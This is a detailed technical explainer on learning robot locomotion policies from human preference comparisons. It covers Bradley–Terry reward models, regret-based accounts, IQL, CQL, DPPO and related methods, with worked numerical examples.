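P(σ0 ≻ σ1) = exp(R0) / (exp(R0) + exp(R1)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R0 − R1)))

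The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how likely each is to win.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one triple, with P short for P(σ0 ≻ σ1), the loss is

loss = −(1 − y) log P − y log(1 − P)

Suppose σ0 has a total of 12 and σ1 a total of 10. The difference is 2, so P is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88. If the person preferred σ0, the loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If they preferred σ1, it is −log 0.12, or 2.13, and the gradient with respect to the difference between the totals is about seven times as large. If the person calls it a tie, the loss can't fall below 0.69, which it reaches when the totals are equal.

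Only the difference between the two totals matters, so totals of −10 and −12 give the same 0.88, and the better of two bad segments still counts as preferred. If both walkers are toppling and one topples more slowly, the slower fall is labelled as preferred, and a learner that copied preferred segments would copy it. A learner that fits a single scoring function to all the labels can learn from other pairs that the slow fall is poor. If people also prefer a shuffle to the slow fall and a steady walk to the shuffle, the function can fit these labels only by scoring the fall well below the walk. The labels give no such evidence about a behaviour that is only ever compared with something worse.

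Even a large set of comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores, because adding the same constant to every step's score changes both segments' totals equally and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters when an attempt can end early. In a grid task where the robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy goes straight there. Adding 2 to every step's score means the robot earns 1 point per step, so the best policy avoids the goal forever, although both versions predict the same preferences. Similarly, a fall ends the walker's attempt, so falling quickly can be the best policy if every step has a negative score.

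The labels indicate the size of a difference through how often people disagree. If 88 out of 100 people prefer σ0, the model implies a difference of log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Assmus and colleagues' method uses several judgements of each pair to estimate the difference this way. If everyone agrees, the estimate is infinite, so perfectly consistent labels show which total is higher but not by how much.

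Knox and colleagues give an example where the right decision depends on the size of the difference in reward, which preference labels leave out. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who always prefers the higher reward will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the learner cannot work out from their labels whether to gamble.

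### Summed reward or regret

In the most common reading of the model, the score is a reward, and people tend to prefer the segment with the higher total reward, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. They propose that people instead judge segments by regret, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best available.

Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return from state s onwards, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and the probability of preferring σ0 becomes

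P(σ0 ≻ σ1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ1) − regret(σ0))))

When each action has only one possible result, the sum simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − (summed reward + V\*(end))

This version accounts for where the robot started and where it ended the segment. In a hypothetical example, one walker starts out pitching forward and recovers as well as possible. Another starts in a fast, steady stride and mistimes its steps, but its momentum carries it forward until the segment ends with its torso leaning badly.

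| | Recovery | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Best return possible from the start | 20 | 30 |
| Reward during the segment | 3 | 6 |
| Best return possible from the end | 17 | 20 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Under summed reward, the difference is 3 in favour of the coast, so a person should prefer it with a probability of 95%. Under regret, the difference is 4 in favour of the recovery, so they should prefer that with a probability of 98%. If people do choose the recovery, a learner that assumes summed reward will learn the wrong thing, because it has to raise the scores of steps in which the walker is pitching forward. The 2023 paper *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studies what happens when a learner makes this mistake and treats regret-based labels as if they described reward.

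Knox and colleagues compare a car that escapes a crash with a scrape to one heading for a wall it has not yet hit. The scrape lowers the first car's reward, but the coming crash has not yet lowered the second's, so the second car has the higher summed reward. The accounts can also differ when the totals are equal. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that gives a reward only at a goal. Two segments that fall short of the goal have the same total, even if one moves towards it and the other moves away.

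When outcomes depend on chance, a bad decision can have a good result, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Regret measures the quality of the decision, so it counts against buying the ticket even if the ticket wins. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regret from a third account, the change in expected return, which is the segment's summed reward plus V\*(end) minus V\*(start). This measure is higher when the ticket wins. When each action has only one possible result, as in the walker's simulator, the change in expected return is the negative of regret, so both accounts rank segments in the same order.

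### Evidence from people

To test the two main accounts on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge a delivery van moving around a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

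They then fitted one number to set the scale of the rewards and measured how well each account predicted held-out preferences. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted people's choices better, but neither account predicted them very well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every actual answer a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 is equivalent to about 54%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because people sometimes answered that two segments were equally good.

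A second analysis supports the same conclusion more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both of the groups large enough to test. When there were few labels, rewards learned under the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often, though both accounts did well with many labels. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward method, so the choice of pairs did not favour regret.

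The van task is very different from judging a walking robot, because participants knew the exact rewards and could see the destination, so they had a reasonable idea of what good driving looked like. Assmus and colleagues object that people may not know the best policy, in which case they cannot estimate how far a segment falls short of it. For example, a person watching a walking robot pitch forward may not know whether any set of torques could save it. They propose instead that people add the reward in the segment to a rough guess of the reward the policy they are watching would go on to earn. This model also favours the robot moving towards the goal, but doesn't require people to imagine perfect behaviour.

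What people judge may also depend on what researchers ask them to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow a chosen account without changing the rewards. Showing people each segment's summed reward or regret, or training them to use the account, brought their answers close to it. In a follow-up, however, people trained in one task did not follow one of the accounts in a new task, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some accounts and settings.

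This matters for the half-cheetah labels described earlier, where people were instructed to favour whichever robot moved further forward. The half-cheetah's reward is mostly forward speed, so following that instruction is close to choosing the segment with the higher summed reward. The labels therefore give little evidence of what people would have preferred without the instruction.

### One label for a hundred steps

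Suppose a segment shows a walker striding well for 90 steps and stumbling in the last ten, and a person prefers the other segment in the pair. The label doesn't identify the bad steps. The model adds up the step scores with equal weight, so training pushes down the score of each good step as strongly as that of each bad one. If similar strides appear in segments that people preferred, training on those pairs raises the good strides' scores again, while the stumble's score keeps falling. This works only if the labelled data contain enough good strides without stumbles.

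The loss for a single pair also does not depend on how each segment's total is divided among its steps, so it does not favour putting the score on the right ones. A total of 12 can come from 0.12 at every step or from 12 at one step and nothing elsewhere. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard learned reward was almost flat within each segment of a task in which a robot arm closes a box, while the true reward varied a great deal. They explain this by saying that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one is ahead. That is a little too strong, since with totals of 12 and 10 the loss still pushes the totals apart about a quarter as strongly as it does when they are equal.

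People may not weigh the steps equally either. An and colleagues suggest that people may attend to one part of a segment and ignore the rest, and Gao and colleagues cite psychological evidence that judgements often depend on a few decisive moments. If a stumble decides the label, the other 90 steps don't affect the person's choice, but the model still counts them.

Gao and colleagues' remedy weights each step by how closely it resembles something an expert did in a demonstration, and replaces the plain sum of scores with a weighted one. With one demonstration and 100 labels, success at closing the box rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. On a lever-pulling task, where the standard method already succeeded 98% of the time, the weighting made almost no difference. The weights may be less suitable for finding faults, because a stumble is probably the part of a segment least like the expert's walking and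 would get the lowest weight even if it was the reason for the label.

### Labelling errors

The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes, but it expects them to become very rare as the difference between segments grows. With a difference of 10, it gives a contrary label a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the loss if one occurs is 10. A few careless answers to easy questions can therefore have a large effect on the scores. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to

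0.9P + 0.05

The prediction for totals of 12 and 10 falls slightly, from 0.88 to 0.84. The loss for a contrary label at a difference of 10 falls much further, from 10 to about 3. This adjustment suits occasional inattention, but it does not correct a bias that many labellers share, such as mistaking speed for good walking.

Christiano and colleagues also compared human labels with labels computed from the true reward. On the simulated robots, human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task, although each human result came from a single training run. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned significantly better from human labels. The researchers had asked people to prefer robots that were standing upright, and the human labels did better even though the true reward already included a bonus for staying upright.

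## Learning a reward from comparisons and then optimising it

The standard way to use comparisons is to first train a reward model, a network that scores each state and action, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs people have labelled. A reinforcement learning algorithm then treats the scores as rewards and searches for a policy with a high total reward. This method relies on the reward model's ability to score behaviour that nobody has compared.

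A reward model learned from a small number of labelled pairs can score every step in a much larger dataset. An and colleagues used between 100 and 500 labelled pairs per task, while the walker's medium-replay data contain 302,000 steps. The drawback is that the second step optimises for whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

### Collecting labels while the robot learns

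Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time in a simulator. They kept updating the policy to earn more predicted reward. People compared clips of its new attempts, and the researchers kept training the reward model on all the comparisons so far. As the policy improved, people compared better behaviour, so the labels still covered what the policy was doing. The researchers found that the new labels also stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

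The researchers' reward model averaged several networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels. They chose questions by drawing many pairs of clips and keeping those on which the networks disagreed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

The main test covered eight simulated robot tasks, with the true reward hidden from the learner. For each task, Christiano and colleagues trained policies on 700 answers from people and, for comparison, on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels computed from the true reward. With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. They can do better because a learned reward can give more useful guidance along the way, for example by crediting a good posture before it produces any speed.

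Since these tasks already had a reward function, the researchers also tried some that did not. They taught the one-legged hopper to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Nobody had to demonstrate a backflip or say which torques produce one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that writing a reward function for the same trick took two hours and produced a flip that was "a lot less elegant". This is OpenAI's own judgement, which the post supports with two animations, not a measurement.

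The method works only if the policy sometimes does something worth preferring. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) tried it on Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, with 15 minutes of human time per run. One of the three runs succeeded. In the other two, the spacecraft only learned to hover, because the policy never produced examples that would have let the person give informative answers. With fixed recordings, this limitation is permanent because the policy cannot make new attempts for people to judge.

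### Doing better than the demonstrations

A learned reward can in principle lead to better behaviour than any demonstration shows. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) aims to achieve this with a method called T-REX. Earlier methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations typically looked for one that made the demonstrations appear near-optimal, so poor demonstrations led to poor policies. T-REX instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make any demonstration look optimal but cannot explain a ranking.

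Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on half-cheetah, hopper and Ant, the four-legged robot. They trained a policy on the true reward for a short time, saved 100 versions of it along the way, and recorded one attempt of 1,000 steps from each. T-REX received only the worst of these attempts, ranked by true return:

| Robot | Number of demonstrations in each test |
|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 9, 12 or 24 |
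| Hopper | 9, 12 or 18 |
| Ant | 12 or 40 |

A handful of ranked attempts provides little training data, so Brown and colleagues cut 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments from them and labelled the segment from the higher-ranked attempt as preferred. Some of these labels must be wrong, since a good attempt can contain a short bad stretch, but the errors matter less when there are many pairs. They trained five networks to learn the reward from the states alone, then trained a new policy in the simulator on the networks' average score, minus the usual penalty for large torques. Training on the penalty alone did not produce any forward movement.

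The T-REX policies travelled further than the best demonstration in every half-cheetah and hopper test. Across these robots and a set of Atari games, they often did more than twice as well. A ranking of poor attempts can therefore be enough to learn good running. However, Brown and colleagues computed the ranking from the true return, so the results don't show that people could have supplied it.

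Extrapolation also assumes that whatever increased from the worst demonstration to the best should keep increasing. This holds for distance travelled, but it may not hold for someone who prefers a brisk walk to a shuffle and dislikes a fast, wide run. If the demonstrations contain only shuffles and walks, the reward model can learn from the ranking that faster is better, and the policy may end up with the gait this person dislikes.

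### Rewards for fixed recordings

In offline learning, each of the two steps happens once. People label some pairs, the reward model scores every step in the dataset, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on the scored data.

The usual reward model for comparison is Preference Transformer, which Changyeon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023. An ordinary reward model scores each step in isolation. Preference Transformer uses a transformer, a network designed for sequences, so the score of a step can depend on earlier steps. This could help with a limp, for example, where each posture looks normal and only the rhythm is wrong. The model also learns how much each step matters, and predicts preferences from a weighted sum of the scores:

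Σ_t w_t r̂_t

These weights could in principle identify the ten stumbling steps in a segment of a hundred. But the model has to learn them from the same single label per pair, and Gao and colleagues find them hard to interpret. In their tests with 100 labels per task, replacing an ordinary reward model with Preference Transformer raised the success rate from 32% to 46% on sweeping an object into a hole, but lowered it from 40% to zero on another sweeping task.

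### How IQL and CQL use the scores

Tu, Sun and colleagues note in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually pair learned rewards with one of two offline algorithms, implicit Q-learning (IQL) or conservative Q-learning (CQL). Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. A network's estimates for actions missing from the recordings are guesses, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose estimates are too high.

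IQL, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, avoids evaluating such actions at all. It learns Q together with V(s), an estimate of how well things can go from state s using the recorded actions. Training fits Q to the target

r̂(s, a) + γ V(s′)

where s′ is the recorded next state and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training fits V to the values of the recorded actions, but penalises V more for being too low than for being too high. V therefore settles above the average recorded action and closer to the best one.

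The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) then measures how good a recorded action is for its state. To get a policy, IQL maximises

E[exp(β A(s, a)) log π(a | s)]

This is weighted cloning, with exp(β × advantage) as the weight. With β = 3, as before, an action with an advantage of −1 gets a weight of about 0.05, and one with an advantage of 0 gets a weight of 1. If a state has one action of each kind and the worse one makes up 40% of the recordings, the policy's probability of choosing it falls to 0.02/0.62, or about 3%.

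Like any method with positive weights, however, IQL can give an unpreferred action less weight but cannot push the policy away from it. An action with no recorded alternative therefore keeps its full probability, even if the labellers marked down every segment containing it and the reward model learned this correctly. The information is lost in the last step, when IQL turns values into a policy.

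CQL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, does not clone. Its policy chooses actions with high estimated values, so it can replace an unpreferred action with one that nobody recorded. To keep the guesses in check, CQL adds a penalty to the training of Q:

α (E[log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a_recorded)])

The first part of the penalty is close to the highest value of any action at a state, and the second is the value of the recorded action. Minimising the difference lowers the values of unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones. The penalty treats all recorded actions alike, whether or not people liked them. At a state where every recorded action leads to a fall, the learned reward lowers the values of those actions, while the penalty raises them relative to the alternatives. Whether the policy avoids the fall depends on which effect is stronger.

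### Joining parts of different trajectories

Because both algorithms learn values, they can combine the good parts of different trajectories, which filtering whole trajectories cannot do. Suppose one recorded walker stumbles, recovers and falls a few seconds later, while another starts badly but passes through the same recovered posture and then walks on steadily. Neither recording is good from start to finish. V is high at the recovered posture because the second walker did well from there, and the target for Q passes this value back to the actions that led the first walker to it. The policy can then learn the recovery from the first walker and the steady walk from the second.

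Joining only works if the rewards are accurate enough. Tu and colleagues give a small example where it fails. The recordings include the routes 1→3→5, 1→4→6, 2→4→5 and 2→4→6. The reward model has learned the following scores from comparisons of these four routes.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1→3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3→5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1→4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2→4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4→5 | 2 | 3 |
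| 4→6 | 1 | 1.5 |

From state 1, the best route is 1→3→5, with a true return of 4. Value learning also evaluates 1→4→5, which joins parts of two recordings. Its true return is only 3, but its learned return is 4.5, so the policy takes it. The learned rewards rank the recorded routes correctly in every comparison. A reward model can therefore fit all its labels and still rank a combination wrongly when no one has compared it.

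To fix this, Tu and colleagues first imitate whole recordings with a high learned return. From state 1, comparing 1→3→5, with a learned return of 4, and 1→4→6, with 3, correctly favours 1→3→5. They gradually increase the influence of Q during training, so that the policy relies more on joining parts of recordings once it already behaves well. However, a policy that stays close to whole recordings also misses some good combinations.

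### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

Even a perfect fit to the labels does not determine the level of the rewards, because a constant added to every step cancels out of the comparisons. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses differences between returns in a proof about how many comparisons a learner needs.

The level of the reward matters when a fall can end an attempt. Suppose a reward model gives a walker 0.5 per step for walking, 0.2 for standing still and 0.1 for toppling over. Toppling over ends the attempt after 100 steps, while walking and standing still last the full 1,000.

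| Added to every step | Walking's lead over toppling in 100 steps | Return for walking | Return for standing | Return for toppling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| −1 | 40 | −500 | −800 | −90 |
| +1 | 40 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 110 |

All three versions predict the same preferences. But when every step has a negative reward, the walker gets the highest return by falling at once, although people ranked toppling last. In offline learning, IQL would then give a recorded fall a positive advantage, because falling prevents further losses, and clone it more strongly than a recovery from the same state. With a large positive constant, the walker has a strong incentive to stay up but little to move, since standing still earns 80% of the return for walking. The constant doesn't matter for half-cheetah, because its attempts always last 1,000 steps and so every return changes by the same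 amount.

The walker and hopper tasks have this problem because their true reward includes 1 point for each upright step. A fall ends the attempt, so nearly every recorded step earns the point. This bonus cancels out when segments are compared, so even labels computed from the true reward contain almost no evidence of it. People can judge a segment worse because it ends in a fall, which lowers the scores of the steps leading up to it, but they cannot show whether those scores should be above or below zero.

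Because the labels did not determine the level of the learned rewards, Christiano and colleagues set the mean to zero by convention. Any step that is worse than average then has a negative reward, so a damaged walker that could only limp would gain by falling if the fall ended the attempt. The researchers also modified the robot tasks so that the environment would not reveal information about the goal. Ending an attempt at a fall does reveal such information, because a robot with positive rewards learns to stay up regardless of the labels.

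An and colleagues saw one failure that fits this account. When they trained Preference Transformer with IQL on 200 labels for hopper, the robot stood still instead of moving forward. A large positive constant would explain this, but so might the labels, because the labelling instructions stressed balance and not falling.

### Inaccurate and flat rewards

An and colleagues also plotted the rewards that a preference-based model predicted for hopper against the true ones, and found that the model had failed to capture the structure of the true reward. Part of such a mismatch can be harmless, because adding a constant to the reward or changing its scale does not affect the predicted order of equally long segments. The learned reward should also differ from the task's own if the people comparing segments care more about balance than speed. We therefore cannot tell from the plot whether the model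 fits badly or accurately reflects different preferences. But the researchers take the mismatch as a reason to avoid reward models altogether, since the policy depends heavily on the quality of the rewards.

The nearly flat scores that Gao and colleagues found on their box-closing task matter especially for unpreferred behaviour. If the scores differ a hundred times less than they should, so do the advantages that IQL calculates from them. An action that should have an advantage of −1 then has one of −0.01, and its weight rises from 0.05 to 0.97. In the earlier example, the policy would choose the unpreferred action 39% of the time instead of 3%. The method would be plain cloning again, even if the reward model ranked every pair correctly.

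Tu and colleagues noticed the same lack of contrast and tried to restore the contrast by rescaling the reward scores. Rescaling a single model's scores enlarges its errors along with the real differences, so they train several reward models, rescale each model's scores and average them. Errors that the models do not share then partly cancel.

Gao and colleagues' own remedy, search-based preference weighting (SPW), addresses the cause by giving more weight to steps that resemble an expert's. If d_t is the distance between a step and the most similar expert step, the step's weight is

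w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d_k/τ)

The weights in a segment add up to 1, and τ controls how unequal they are. A very large τ makes them equal, which gives the ordinary reward model. The best setting in the tests was 0.7. The weights apply only while the reward model is learning. IQL then uses the step scores in the normal way, so any improvement comes from better scores. With 200 labels from people, SPW closed the box in 56% of attempts, compared with 19% for Preference Transformer, and swept the object into the hole in 70%, compared with 39%. In these robot-arm tasks, a few moments such as grasping the lid decide success. Walking has fewer such moments, so the gain may be smaller there. SPW still can't determine a constant added to every step's score, because the weights add up to 1 and the constant cancels when two segments are compared.

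In *Optimal Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) leave out the reward model. They give every step in a preferred segment a reward of 1 and every step in a rejected segment −1, then run any offline reinforcement learning algorithm. They prove that no other rewards between −1 and 1 explain the labels better if each pair has one label and no step appears in two segments. However, if a rejected segment contains 90 good strides before a stumble, those strides all get −1 too, so the offline algorithm has to work out which steps were good and which were bad.

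### Choosing better questions

Labels take human time, so a learner should ask about the most informative pairs. Choosing pairs on which reward models' predictions differ, as Christiano and colleagues did, can waste questions on behaviour that no good policy would show. For example, the predictions may differ on which of two falls is worse, even though the answer would not change the policy.

OPRIDE, the method of Yang and colleagues, looks at disagreement about value instead. It trains several reward models and a value function V_i for each, then selects the pair of trajectories τ1 and τ2 with the largest

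|(V_i(τ1) − V_j(τ1)) − (V_i(τ2) − V_j(τ2))|

This is large when one value function assigns the first trajectory a much higher value than the second and another does not. With only ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten robot-arm tasks, against 31 for Preference Transformer and 57 for the next best method. On a sweeping task, it scored 79 with these questions, 29 with random ones and 18 with questions chosen by disagreement between reward models. On the D4RL locomotion data, most of its gains were only a few points.

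The other half of OPRIDE deals with rewards that are too high. It lowers the discount factor where the estimates of Q vary most, with 0.7 to 0.8 working best. At 0.7, a reward ten steps away counts for about 3% of its size, compared with 90% at 0.99, so the policy cannot rely on doubtful later rewards. But this is cautious only if the values are positive, as they are in Yang and colleagues' theory, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the values were negative, a lower discount factor would shrink the expected losses and make doubtful actions look better. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined therefore matters here too, because it can change the sign of the values.

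In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid asking any new questions by reusing labels from related tasks. They assume that some preferences, such as for efficient and stable movement, carry over between tasks. Their method needs new attempts in the simulator, so it does not work from recordings alone.

### Separate preferences for speed, stability and smoothness

A single label has to combine everything a person cares about. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate label for each criterion instead. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to run at a commanded speed on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. A large language model, GPT-5-mini, compared numerical records of two trajectories. It gave separate labels for how closely the robot followed the commanded velocity, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. A network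 learned a score for each criterion, and the researchers combined the scores with weights they set by hand. On flat ground, the weights were 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness.

Asking the language model about velocity, stability and smoothness separately gave more accurate labels than asking for one overall judgement. Its overall judgements agreed with an expert-written reward on 63% of pairs. With separate questions, each asked several times, its answers agreed with the corresponding part of that reward on 88% of pairs for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. With 500 labelled pairs, the resulting policies followed the commanded speed about as well as policies trained on the full expert reward, and better on some terrains.

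Chen and colleagues then trained policies with some of the scores left out, using 2,000 pairs and three training runs for each combination.

| Scores used | Result |
|---|---|
| Velocity only | Close to zero |
| Stability only | Slightly better, still very low |
| Smoothness only | Some useful walking, low return |
| Velocity and stability | No real improvement |
| Smoothness and one other | Better than smoothness alone, mainly in learning speed when the other is stability |
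| All three | Nearly twice the best pair |

Velocity alone failed, even though the task was to follow a commanded velocity. A robot that cannot yet stand gets little useful guidance from a score for speed. The benefit of smoothness may come more from penalising stumbles, or from more accurate labels, than from smooth control. The smoothness question also included an instruction for the language model to prefer whichever trajectory stumbled less, even if its actions were slightly less smooth, and the smoothness labels were the most accurate of the three.

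In this method, the researchers choose the weights that determine how much speed to give up for a steadier gait, and the comparisons don't inform that choice. The choice is itself a preference, and for the user who dislikes a fast, wide gait, it could matter more than any of the labels.

MAPL also has a feature that removes the arbitrary constant, though Chen and colleagues adopted it to speed up learning and raise returns. The reward for a step is the change in score, z_t − z_(t−1), where z_t is the combined score of the state at time t. A constant added to every score cancels in the subtraction. With a discount factor γ, the rewards in an attempt add up to

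(1 − γ)(z_1 + γ z_2 + γ² z_3 + …) − z_0

where the last state's score repeats forever once the attempt has ended. A robot that ends its attempt by falling is therefore stuck with the low score of its final state, and cannot gain by cutting its losses. Without this feature, MAPL learned more slowly and ended with much worse policies on all four terrains. Adding it to two competing methods often made their training stall or become unstable, so it seems to need scores that are already fairly accurate.

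## Training the policy directly on comparisons

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without learning a reward function. One of them is Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), which An and colleagues used to train the walker in the opening example. DPPO moves the policy's actions towards those in preferred segments and, unlike weighted cloning, away from those in unpreferred ones. The constant λ sets how strongly DPPO moves the policy away from unpreferred actions.

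An and colleagues argue that predicting which of two segments a person will prefer is easier than recovering a reward, because the labels are examples of exactly what the predictor must output. Their method, DPPO, therefore learns to predict preferences between whole segments without assigning rewards to individual steps.

### DPPO's distance and score

DPPO first measures how far the policy is from a segment. At each recorded state, it takes the policy's action and the recorded action and computes the straight-line distance between the two sets of torques. The policy's distance from the segment is the mean over its n steps:

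d(π, σ) = (1/n) Σ_t E‖ã_t − a_t‖

Here a_t is the recorded action at step t and ã_t is the action the policy would take in the same state. The expectation E averages over the policy's choices if they are random. In the experiments the policy gave one fixed action per state, because a random policy performed no differently. The calculation needs no simulator, since it only uses states already in the recordings.

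For a labelled pair, let d⁺ be the distance to the preferred segment and d⁻ the distance to the unpreferred one. The policy's score on the pair is

log [exp(−d⁺) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−λd⁻))] = log logistic(λd⁻ − d⁺)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with closeness to the policy in place of total reward. Training maximises the average score over many pairs.

With λ = 1, only the difference between the distances matters, so the score stays the same if the policy moves away from both segments by the same amount. An and colleagues introduced λ, a number between 0 and 1, to penalise this drift. The table gives the score for distances of 0.3 and 0.4, and again after both have grown by 1. In the last two columns, which apply to the first case, "pull" is the gain in score per unit of movement towards the preferred segment, and "push" is the gain per unit of movement away from the unpreferred one.

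| λ | Score at d⁺ = 0.3, d⁻ = 0.4 | Score at d⁺ = 1.3, d⁻ = 1.4 | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.64 | −0.64 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | −0.74 | −1.04 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0 | −0.85 | −1.54 | 0.57 | 0 |

The pull toward the preferred segment is g = 1 − logistic(λd⁻ − d⁺), and the push away from the unpreferred one is λ times g. At λ = 0, the unpreferred segment drops out of the score, and DPPO becomes a form of cloning that copies preferred segments. An and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for the walker, hopper and half-cheetah, which made the push half as strong as the pull. They used 0.1 for a robot hand holding a pen and a robot arm working in a kitchen.

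### From a few hundred labels to the whole dataset

Training DPPO on the labelled pairs alone would leave most of the recordings unused, so An and colleagues first train a preference predictor, a network that takes two segments and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. It adapts the transformer from Preference Transformer, which has to score every step. The predictor instead turns each step into a vector, combines the vectors and computes a preference score from the result.

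The predictor's loss is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled pairs plus a smoothness term:

ν E[(P(σ ≻ σ′) − 0.5)²]

The segment σ′ comes from the same recording as σ, but its start is shifted earlier or later by a random number of steps with a standard deviation of 20. Two 100-step segments that start 20 steps apart share 80 steps. A person could hardly tell them apart, so the predicted probability should be close to 0.5. Without the smoothness term, the predictor sometimes output a strong preference between two almost identical segments.

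The term is not the main reason for DPPO's results, at least on the pen tasks. When An and colleagues added it to Preference Transformer with IQL, the average score on those tasks rose from 48.0 to 51.8, far below DPPO's 75.7. On the kitchen tasks, the average rose from 44.1 to 49.4, close to DPPO's 51.0.

DPPO then draws random pairs of segments from the full dataset and labels each pair with the predictor's choice. The policy trains on these labels for a million updates. A pair labeled with 51% confidence counts as much as one labeled with 99% confidence. An and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method does not model errors in people's labels. If the predictor has wrongly learned that faster is always better, it will repeat the mistake across the whole dataset.

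DPPO seems to need the generated labels. *PAWS* (2026), which presents another preference-based method built on a learned advantage function, tested DPPO without the unlabelled dataset, and it did worse than all the other baselines on every task. The labels in that test came from a trained policy standing in for an expert, not from people.

DPPO still learns a model of people's preferences, but it avoids some of the problems of a learned reward. It never adds up rewards over attempts of different lengths, so it has no undetermined constant that could make falling early worthwhile. However, it cannot credit an action for what happens long afterwards. It does not connect a recovery in one recording with the steady walk that could follow it in another, unless the predictor happens to rank the segment with the recovery higher.

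### When the push outweighs the pull

The same segment can lose one comparison and win the next, so a push in one pair doesn't mean that training moves the policy away from the segment overall. Suppose the segment wins a share p of its comparisons. Each win pulls the policy towards it with strength g, and each loss pushes the policy away with strength λg. The factor g differs between pairs, but not by much. With λ = 0.5 and distances of up to 1, it stays between 0.38 and 0.73. If we treat it as equal for all pairs, the net pull is proportional to

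p − λ(1 − p)

which is negative only when p is below λ/(1 + λ).

| Share of comparisons won | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0 |

At λ = 0.5, the setting for the locomotion tasks, DPPO pushes the policy away from a segment only if the segment wins less than a third of its comparisons. The policy therefore still moves slightly towards a segment that wins 40%, even though that segment is worse than most of the data. The pen and kitchen tasks used λ = 0.1, which lowers the threshold to one in eleven, so DPPO pushed those policies away from very few segments.

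DPPO draws its pairs at random, so the share of comparisons a segment wins is roughly the share of the dataset that it beats. At λ = 0.5 the policy therefore moves away from about the worst third of the segments, however good or bad they are. In the walker's medium-expert data, much of that third is probably competent walking by the medium policy. In a dataset where half the segments show stumbling, the policy is still pulled weakly towards the less severe stumbles, because they fall outside the worst third.

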